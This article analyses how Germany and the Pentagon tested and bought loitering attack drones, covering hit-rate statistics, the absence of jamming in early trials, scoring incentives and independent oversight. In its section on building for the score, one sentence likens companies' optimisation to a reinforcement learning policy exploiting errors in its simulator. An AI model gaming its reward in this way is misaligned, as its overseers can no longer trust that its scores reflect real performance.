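In December, Breuer said both the HX-2 and the Virtus had a more than 90% chance of destroying their targets. That is a remarkable change from about two months earlier, when all four launches missed. Four misses in four launches give a 95% interval of 0 to 60% for the hit rate, and a drone with a 90% hit rate would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row.

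Chance is therefore a poor explanation, though Breuer did not say how many launches there were. If, for example, the Virtus hit its target in ten of 11 launches in December (91%), the two months together would have 15 launches and five misses. With the same chance of a hit in both months, those five misses would include all four October launches only about once in 270 times. Chance might play a larger role if the 90% combined both makers' results, because a very good score for the HX-2 could then hide a worse one for the Virtus.

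Real improvement is more plausible. Two months is long enough to replace a battery or correct a guidance fault, especially after a failure that engineers can examine. Easier conditions may also have contributed. A German army video from the Altmark range shows attacks on a truck-sized target. December in Germany is also easier on batteries than equatorial heat, although cold causes its own problems. But heat cannot explain the October misses in Germany. To separate improvement from easier conditions, testers would have to fly the December version on the October courses.

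The Virtus passed a German test campaign with live warheads at the end of August 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). By early December, a Danish reconnaissance regiment had completed its operator training, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026). Both suggest the product is maturing, but neither provides a hit rate in combat.

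### Germany buys before the tests are finished

On 25 February 2026, the German parliament's budget committee approved initial contracts worth about €270 million for each company. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the quantities as 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones. The first drones are due to go to Germany's armoured brigade in Lithuania in 2027. In April, the committee approved a third agreement, probably for Rheinmetall, worth up to about €2.4 billion, according to Defensemirror.com's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026).

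The HX-2 contract works out at about €63,000 per drone, including warheads, software, ground equipment and support. If 90% of the drones hit, each hit costs about €70,000. At the 36% hit rate in the Ukrainian document, each hit costs about €176,000, and the brigade needs two and a half times as many drones for the same number of hits.

The committee attached conditions because it was buying an unfinished product. It limited purchases to €1 billion per company unless parliament agrees to more. The government can cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests, according to Defense News (2026). DroneXL reports that both companies must offer the army their latest technology. By November, firm orders covered only the drones needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The army can buy the rest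 only after a drone passes.

The live-warhead trials at Meppen were an important part of that qualification. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that both drones passed, but that the procurement office disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rates. The trials covered the last part of a mission, from the approach to the explosion. But according to the front-line reports, many of the HX-2's failures began earlier, for example at launch or in the video link. Qualification also has to show that the system's components work together, and that work was still under way in November.

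Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*, explains that German law treats these weapons as munitions, so they do not need certification as aircraft. The defence ministry is buying, testing and training at the same time. Wiegold notes that the ministry plans for a product that "matures with the customer", which Germans normally complain about.

There is a good case for this approach, because a drone that spends five years in testing may be ready only for jammers that are no longer in use. Soldiers also find faults that engineers miss, and the HF-1 improved because its maker acted on users' complaints. According to Resilience Media, Alex Kinash of the navigation company Vermeer told a conference that nothing works when it first arrives at the front, but that crews and makers adapt it quickly.

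The main argument against it, according to the same article, is that Ukrainian soldiers often have to choose between a weapon they know works and a new one that might be better, and people can die if the new one turns out to be worse. An army can also end up with a store full of early versions, as Ukraine did with the HF-1.

Germany's brigade in Lithuania is not at war, so its soldiers can find faults in catapults, cameras and instructions during exercises, but they will not face the jammers that Russian units use in Ukraine. Germany depends on Ukrainian results to find the faults that appear under jamming. Two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was including those results in its assessment, which makes it more important that Ukrainian units record every attempt and the reason for every loss.

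Buying a small batch early seems justified on this evidence, because the army can start training and loses little if the drone fails. The main order should depend on tests of complete missions, in which ordinary soldiers unpack the drone, launch it, fly it through jamming and find a target without being given its position. If 29 such missions in a row succeeded, the army could be 95% confident of a success rate above 90% under those conditions. The tests would use less than 1% of the 4,300 HX-2s the army plans to buy.

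## The Pentagon's Drone Dominance trials and what a purchasing test leaves out

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program tests drones before ordering them, whereas Germany signed contracts for the HX-2 and the Virtus before it had finished testing them. Companies bring finished drones to a trial called a Gauntlet, soldiers fly them, and the Pentagon orders from the highest scorers soon afterwards. The programme has $1.1 billion for four rounds. *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026), written by two of its leaders, gives the goal as more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. In the first two rounds, the Pentagon bought only small one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target.

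This approach keeps the Pentagon from buying a weapon that looks good only in a proposal. NSWC Crane's *Drone Dominance Program Phase I* (2025), the notice from the Navy centre that handles the contracts, limits payment to drones that the government has received and accepted. But a score measures a drone's performance only in the conditions tested, and the first Gauntlet did not include jamming.

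### The first Gauntlet

The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning in Georgia and ended on 1 March 2026. Metz described it four days later at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). About 100 operators from the Army, the Marines and special operations units flew drones from 25 companies. They were experienced pilots, but most of the drones were new to them, and they had two hours of training on each. Operators had also helped design the missions.

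In the long-distance mission, they had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 km away in a pine forest, first with one drone and then with several at once, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. A second mission took place in an urban setting. In an optional third mission, company pilots flew drones with live warheads for bonus points.

The score combined three assessments. Evaluators measured accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target. Operators rated each drone and said whether they would take it to war. Inspectors judged whether each company could produce its drone in large numbers. The British company Skycutter came first with 99.3 points, and 11 companies received orders, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones for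 about $150 million.

Official documents strongly imply that nobody jammed the drones in the scored flights. In their written testimony, West and Metz expect counter-drone measures to increase in later phases. At the hearing, Metz said the second round would add "a full counter-UAS [uncrewed aircraft system] environment", in which the testers would deny the drones satellite navigation and communications. Two trade publications are more direct. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* places the long-distance flights "in a non-jamming environment", and Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the first round explicitly did not test resistance to counter-drone measures.

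The forest also caused radio problems. By the inverse-square rule, a drone 10 km from its pilot receives a sixteenth of the signal it had at 2.5 km. Trees weaken the signal further, especially when the drone descends towards its target and they come between it and the pilot. Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that the organisers had not intended this effect but found it useful. The companies may not have expected it either, since an early notice quoted by DefenseScoop had told them to prepare for a 10 km strike "across open territory".

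Skycutter's drone received its commands through a fibre-optic cable, so trees did not weaken the signal. Zoldi reports that many other successful attacks used automated terminal guidance. Both methods helped in the forest, and both also work against jamming. But flying among trees does not test a drone against false satellite signals or a jammer that follows its radio to a new frequency, so a drone that did well there could still fail against a jammer.

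### What the 24% counts

Officials quoted in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) said that only 24% of drones reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet. They did not say whether this meant 24% of flights, individual aircraft or models.

The 24% most likely refers to models, because six of 25 is exactly 24%. It could also be a share of all the drones flown. Defense Daily describes four drones flying to targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 km. If each company sent one drone to each distance, only a quarter of the drones had a target at 10 km, and 24% would be an excellent result because nearly all of those arrived. The officials presumably did not mean this, since they wrote "only 24%".

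If the report that six of the 25 models reached 10 km is correct, at least five of the 11 companies that received orders had a drone that did not. Ordering those drones was not necessarily a mistake, since a drone can be useful in a town without flying that far. But a unit that received one would need to know its range, which a combined score does not show.

The small number of flights also limits what can be concluded from the scores. Zoldi reports roughly 800 sorties across four kinds of mission, an average of 32 per company, or eight per company for each kind of mission. A drone that succeeded on all eight could still have a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. On the programme's website, quoted by DefenseScoop, officials called the ranking a snapshot and not a statement about the best drones in the industry.

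### The second Gauntlet

The second round began with a qualifier at Camp Grayling in Michigan in June 2026. According to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), 49 companies brought 79 systems. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) required long-range drones to fly at least 10 km. Close-quarters drones had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room, amid radio interference like that of a city.

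The final took place at Fort Carson in Colorado in late summer. Operators flew 1,858 sorties on 23 platforms from 19 companies, and all 11 long-distance platforms reached 15 km. The 23 platforms appear to be entries rather than distinct designs. Harper lists 11 entries in the long-distance contest and 12 in the close-quarters one. Four companies entered both, and one of them, Neros, says it used the same drone platform for each.

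| | First Gauntlet | Second Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 25 | 23 |
| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operator training | 2 hours per system | About 3 days (planned) |
| Longest mission | 10 km | 20 km (planned) |
| Jamming | None in scored flights | Planned throughout, details unpublished |
| Long-distance result | 24% reached 10 km | All 11 entries reached 15 km |
| Drones ordered | About 30,000 | About 60,000 (planned) |

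Some of the rise from 24% to 100% probably reflects progress, but the qualifier had already removed any long-range drone that could not fly 10 km. Applying that rule to the first Gauntlet would have raised the share reaching 10 km to 100% without any drone improving. The result does show that the remaining drones could fly farther than the qualifier required, since they reached 15 km.

The published figures do not show how reliably the drones reached 15 km, because each drone may have needed only one success, as in the Abu Dhabi time trial. If flights are independent, a drone that succeeds on one flight in four has a 94% chance of at least one success in ten. If all 11 drones were that unreliable and each flew ten times, there would still be a 53% chance that every one of them reached 15 km at least once. Reaching 15 km also does not mean that a drone hit a target there. The figures would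 be much more useful if they included the number of long-distance launches and hits for each drone.

### The jammers at Fort Carson

The Pentagon planned for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates its work against enemy drones, to act as the opponent in the trials. Metz told the senators that the task force's goal would be "to knock down all the drones". Zoldi lists heavy radio jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and missions with several drones in the air at once among the planned conditions.

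The Ukrainian company Phantom Defense built the counter-drone environment, according to *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* (Mukhina, 2026). The organisers invited it to continue. This is sensible because a company with recent experience against Russian drones probably knows more about current methods than a unit with old jammers like those in the Alaska trial.

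The results officials announced do not include the number of jammed flights, the jammers' frequencies and power, or the number of drones the jamming stopped. Perennial Autonomy, which came first in the long-distance contest, says its drones worked "under heavily contested conditions", but that is the maker's description. Without separate success rates for flights with the jammers on and off, nobody outside the programme can measure how much the jamming affected the results.

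The rankings changed a great deal between the two rounds. Of the 11 companies that received orders after the first Gauntlet, only Skycutter, Neros and ModalAI won again in the second. Four others from that group, Auterion, Griffon Aerospace, Ascent AeroSystems and Ukrainian Defense Drones, competed again but did not win. Swarm Defense Technologies, Vector and XTEND Reality, which had not won in the first round, won in the second.

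Jamming may explain part of this, but the missions, training and supply rules also changed, and companies had six months to improve their drones. Skycutter fell to fourth in the long-distance contest and did not place in the close-quarters one, although Inside Unmanned Systems had suggested that electronic warfare might strengthen the position of fibre-optic drones. If Skycutter flew with the same cable as before, one possible reason is that the cable was 12.4 miles (20 km) long, which leaves nothing for detours on a 20 km mission.

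### How much the drones did themselves

People flew most of these drones for most of each mission. The rules for the second round did not require autonomy, although S2MARTS expected drones with advanced features to do better than those that need constant steering. Metz told the senators that some drones at Fort Benning recognised their targets automatically over the last 100 metres.

The second-round winners offered similar functions. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, quotes Neros as saying its Archer AI can fly itself "to an operator-selected target". That is terminal guidance, so a person still chooses the target. Perennial claims "precise, autonomous engagement" but does not explain which decisions its software makes.

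The Gauntlets therefore measure how well a pilot and a drone work together, and are better evidence about radios, batteries, screens and pilot training than about learned flight controllers. If the software steers only for the last 100 metres, a failure at 8 km is unlikely to come from a gap between its simulated training and reality.

### Conditions missing from the test

Flights without jamming don't show how a drone performs under jamming. A test that leaves out a condition such as jamming can also rank the wrong drone first. Suppose drone A succeeds on 90% of missions without jamming and 20% with it, while drone B succeeds on 70% and 60%. A test without jammers will favour A. But if the enemy jams half the missions, A succeeds 55% of the time and B 65%. B is the better choice whenever the enemy jams more than a third of missions. Jamming brought down 31% of the sorties flown by Jajcay's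 team in Ukraine, so at least that share met jamming.

The Pentagon knew about this omission and planned to correct it in the second round, but it had already ordered 30,000 drones from 11 companies. Four of those companies, Napatree, Nokturnal AI, Halo Aeronautics and Farage Precision, did not enter the second Gauntlet at Fort Carson, so it provides no evidence of how their drones cope with jamming. These include Napatree's drone, which operators at Fort Benning had rated highest.

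Buyers can learn little about jamming from the operators' ratings, because the operators had not seen the drones jammed. Metz said that answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measurement, which makes them a good summary of what the operators had experienced.

### Company crews and company engineers

A company's own pilot may have flown a drone for hundreds of hours and learned which warning to ignore and how long the video takes to recover after it freezes. A soldier with a few hours of training would not know this, so a trial with company crews can miss problems such as a confusing screen or a poor manual.

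The Gauntlets test whether ordinary soldiers can operate the drones better than many demonstrations do, because soldiers fly the scored missions. Zoldi reports that at Fort Benning, some companies with capable aircraft did badly because their controls, documents or training did not prepare an average soldier in about two hours. A test with company pilots would probably have missed these problems.

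Company staff could still influence the results. Metz praised their ability to modify systems "on-the-fly" at Fort Benning while soldiers tried to hit targets 10 km away. This is useful during development, but a platoon at the front may have no engineer to call. Such help does not always hide a problem, since the HX-2 still crashed when Helsing's staff accompanied a Ukrainian unit. But it makes a score harder to interpret.

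Under the second round's rules, companies should not expect contact with the operators during the scenarios, and training time rose from two hours to about three days. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026), which describes an earlier plan for four days, suggests that longer training may favour more capable drones that need more skill. The right amount depends on the buyer, so the Pentagon should give the operators as much training as ordinary units will receive. Otherwise, the test will favour drones that those units cannot use well.

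Company pilots still flew the June qualifier. Using them saves soldiers' time and is a reasonable way to reject drones that cannot fly 10 km even with an expert pilot. But a company with a weak pilot could fail even if its drone's controls would have suited soldiers well.

### Building for the score

Companies that know how a buyer will score them have a reason to improve whatever earns points and neglect the rest. Before the first round, the Pentagon announced that the score would depend mainly on two missions, probably a 10 km strike in the open and a 1 km strike in a simulated town, each with a dummy payload of at least 2 kg. A company could respond by fitting a bigger battery, which soldiers would also want, or by choosing a radio that works perfectly in open country but has no defence against jamming.

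This resembles the way a reinforcement learning policy exploits errors in its simulator. It can happen without cheating, because the companies have limited time and money, and a feature that earns no points is an obvious one to postpone.

S2MARTS reduced this problem in the second round by keeping the full scenarios secret, which makes it harder to prepare for particular ones, and by telling companies to design for uncertainty. But it also decided not to share the scoring method or calculations, even after the event, so outsiders cannot check whether a drone won by hitting targets, by being easy to carry or by having an acceptable supply chain.

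Choosing the highest scorers also favours companies that were lucky. Muratore and colleagues proved this for policies chosen in simulation, and the same reasoning applies to a contest in which wind, pilots and terrain vary between flights. Some winners will do worse in the next test even if their drones have not changed. The Pentagon could estimate this effect by flying a few unmodified drones from the first order alongside the new entries at Fort Carson.

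### The drone that arrives after the test

A company can build a few test drones by hand, with carefully chosen motors and its best technicians, but a factory then has to make thousands. The second Gauntlet sensibly guarded against this difference by requiring each qualifying company to deliver 120 drones two weeks before the event. Soldiers trained and flew with those drones, and any company that missed the deadline was eliminated.

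The safeguard does not cover changes made later. Metz told the senators that some companies may retrain the models in their drones nightly or weekly. This could help a drone recognise a new kind of vehicle, but a software update can also invalidate earlier test results, as Amazon found with its altitude sensor. Companies must update their manuals when a design change affects how soldiers use or maintain the drone. Repeating the relevant flights after such a change would be at least as important.

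The second round excluded Chinese motors and batteries. Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner SkyFall, which makes 123,000 drones a month, redesigned their drone to remove Chinese parts, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). A different motor can change how quickly a drone responds, and a different battery can change its range. Results from Ukraine are therefore weaker evidence about the American version until someone has compared the two in flight.

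The clearest possible mismatch between the drones tested and the drones delivered is in fibre-optic cable. Under the second round's rules, a company with a fibre-optic system has to supply cable with only 10% of its drones, or 500 in an order of 5,000. If the company earned its score mostly with cable but supplied only the required 500, the score would apply to a tenth of the order, and soldiers would also receive 4,500 drones that depend on radio.

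The organisers recognised part of this problem and tested fibre-optic drones with and without cable at the qualifier. Programme official Leo Burkardt explained that the Pentagon did not want drones to depend on a single means of communication, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Publishing separate scores for the two versions would let units plan for the one they receive.

### An enemy with two weeks to respond

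At the March hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen said Ukrainian companies had told her they changed their drones every two weeks. Breaking Defense's *Drone Dominance* (2026) reports that she doubted the United States could compete with a new round every six months. Burkardt put the pace of change at about 45 days.

The Pentagon expected deliveries from the first order to take five months. That is long enough for about 11 changes at the Ukrainian pace Shaheen described, or three at Burkardt's. A drone could pass a test in March against every jammer then in use and reach its unit in August, after the enemy has switched to a different one.

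Metz replied that software already changes much faster than the aircraft. That works for some problems, since a software update can change a radio's pattern of frequencies or improve recognition of camouflaged vehicles. Other problems require a larger antenna or a thermal camera, so the aircraft needs spare connections and computing power for parts that its designers have not yet chosen.

A hired opponent also has less time and freedom than a real enemy. It faces each drone for a few weeks and follows safety rules, while an enemy can recover wrecks, take the radio apart and spend months looking for a weakness. Buying 60,000 drones from a few companies gives an enemy more reason to make that effort, because one successful countermeasure works against thousands of aircraft.

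For the third phase, S2MARTS plans a longer-lasting test environment that may include satellite jamming and other defences. Companies could then change their drones and try again within weeks. This would measure how quickly a company recovers when the opponent finds a weakness, which a single contest cannot do. The call for this phase closed on 13 October 2026, according to the *Drone Dominance* page of NSTXL, the consortium that handles applications.

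### Looking for a place like Ukraine

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which now runs the programme jointly with a Pentagon test agency, began looking for such an environment before the Gauntlets. Trent Emeneker, who helped run DIU's June 2025 trial in Alaska, told Defense News that engineers needed to work beside soldiers in the field "all the time".

That summer DIU set up the Range Strike Group to find out which rules stood in the way and recommend changes. The problem remained in 2026, when Burkardt told companies that arranging each jamming test with the aviation and communications regulators was slow. He offered no near-term solution.

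At Fort Carson, the Pentagon brought Ukrainian experience to an American range instead of taking American drones to Ukraine. This gave many companies access to an opponent they could not have hired or legally imitated themselves. But American rules about jamming and satellite navigation still applied, and the front also has mud, exhausted crews and enemy fire. The Pentagon could send a few drones from each large order to Ukrainian crews, who would record every launch and the cause of every loss. Those records would show whether high scores at Fort Carson predict hits at the front.

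### Who checks the result

DIU and the Test Resource Management Center, which jointly run the Gauntlets, also have an interest in the programme's success, and the public depends on officials for the results. Terrill reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had awarded one competitor, Perennial, a $500 million contract through the task force that was to play the enemy. There is no sign that this affected Perennial's score, but an independent evaluator could rule it out.

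The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses weapons separately from the people who buy them and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. A staff that small can hardly observe a new Gauntlet contest every six months while also following missiles, ships and aircraft. With little effort, though, it could still check the flight records of one contest and publish hits per launch with and without jamming.

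### The case for buying early

Exhaustive testing delays delivery, and test reports do not show the harm this does. Soldiers without drones cannot learn to use them, and a drone that takes years to pass may face an enemy it was not designed for. Burkardt said the programme was happy to get "the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later.

The low price supports West's argument. He told the senators that the Pentagon had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone. A $5,000 drone that hits its target on one launch in three costs $15,000 per hit, not counting the warhead, so it can be a better purchase than a reliable drone at the older price.

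The first order was also a limited risk, at $150 million or about 14% of the programme's budget. Metz expected the military to use most of the drones in training within months, where a failure would do little harm and might reveal faults that two weeks of testing in Georgia had missed. The test had already exposed weak radios and confusing controls before the Pentagon spent the money. Three of the companies that won no order at Fort Benning later returned with drones good enough to win one.

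However, low prices help only if a unit can make up for failures by launching more drones. Suppose each drone has a one-in-three chance of a hit. If failures are independent, five drones have an 87% chance of at least one hit. But if the drones fail because a jammer stops every drone of that type on two missions out of three, the chance stays at 33% however many the unit launches.

The Pentagon has strong reason to test for jamming before a large order, even if it postpones tests of durability or convenience. A radio that cannot cope with the enemy's jammers affects the whole stock, whereas a crew can replace a drone with a loose propeller by launching another. Metz acknowledged that units could use the first drones in combat if necessary. Before that happens, the Pentagon should fly samples of all 11 models against the opponent from Fort Carson, starting with the four whose makers did not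 compete there.
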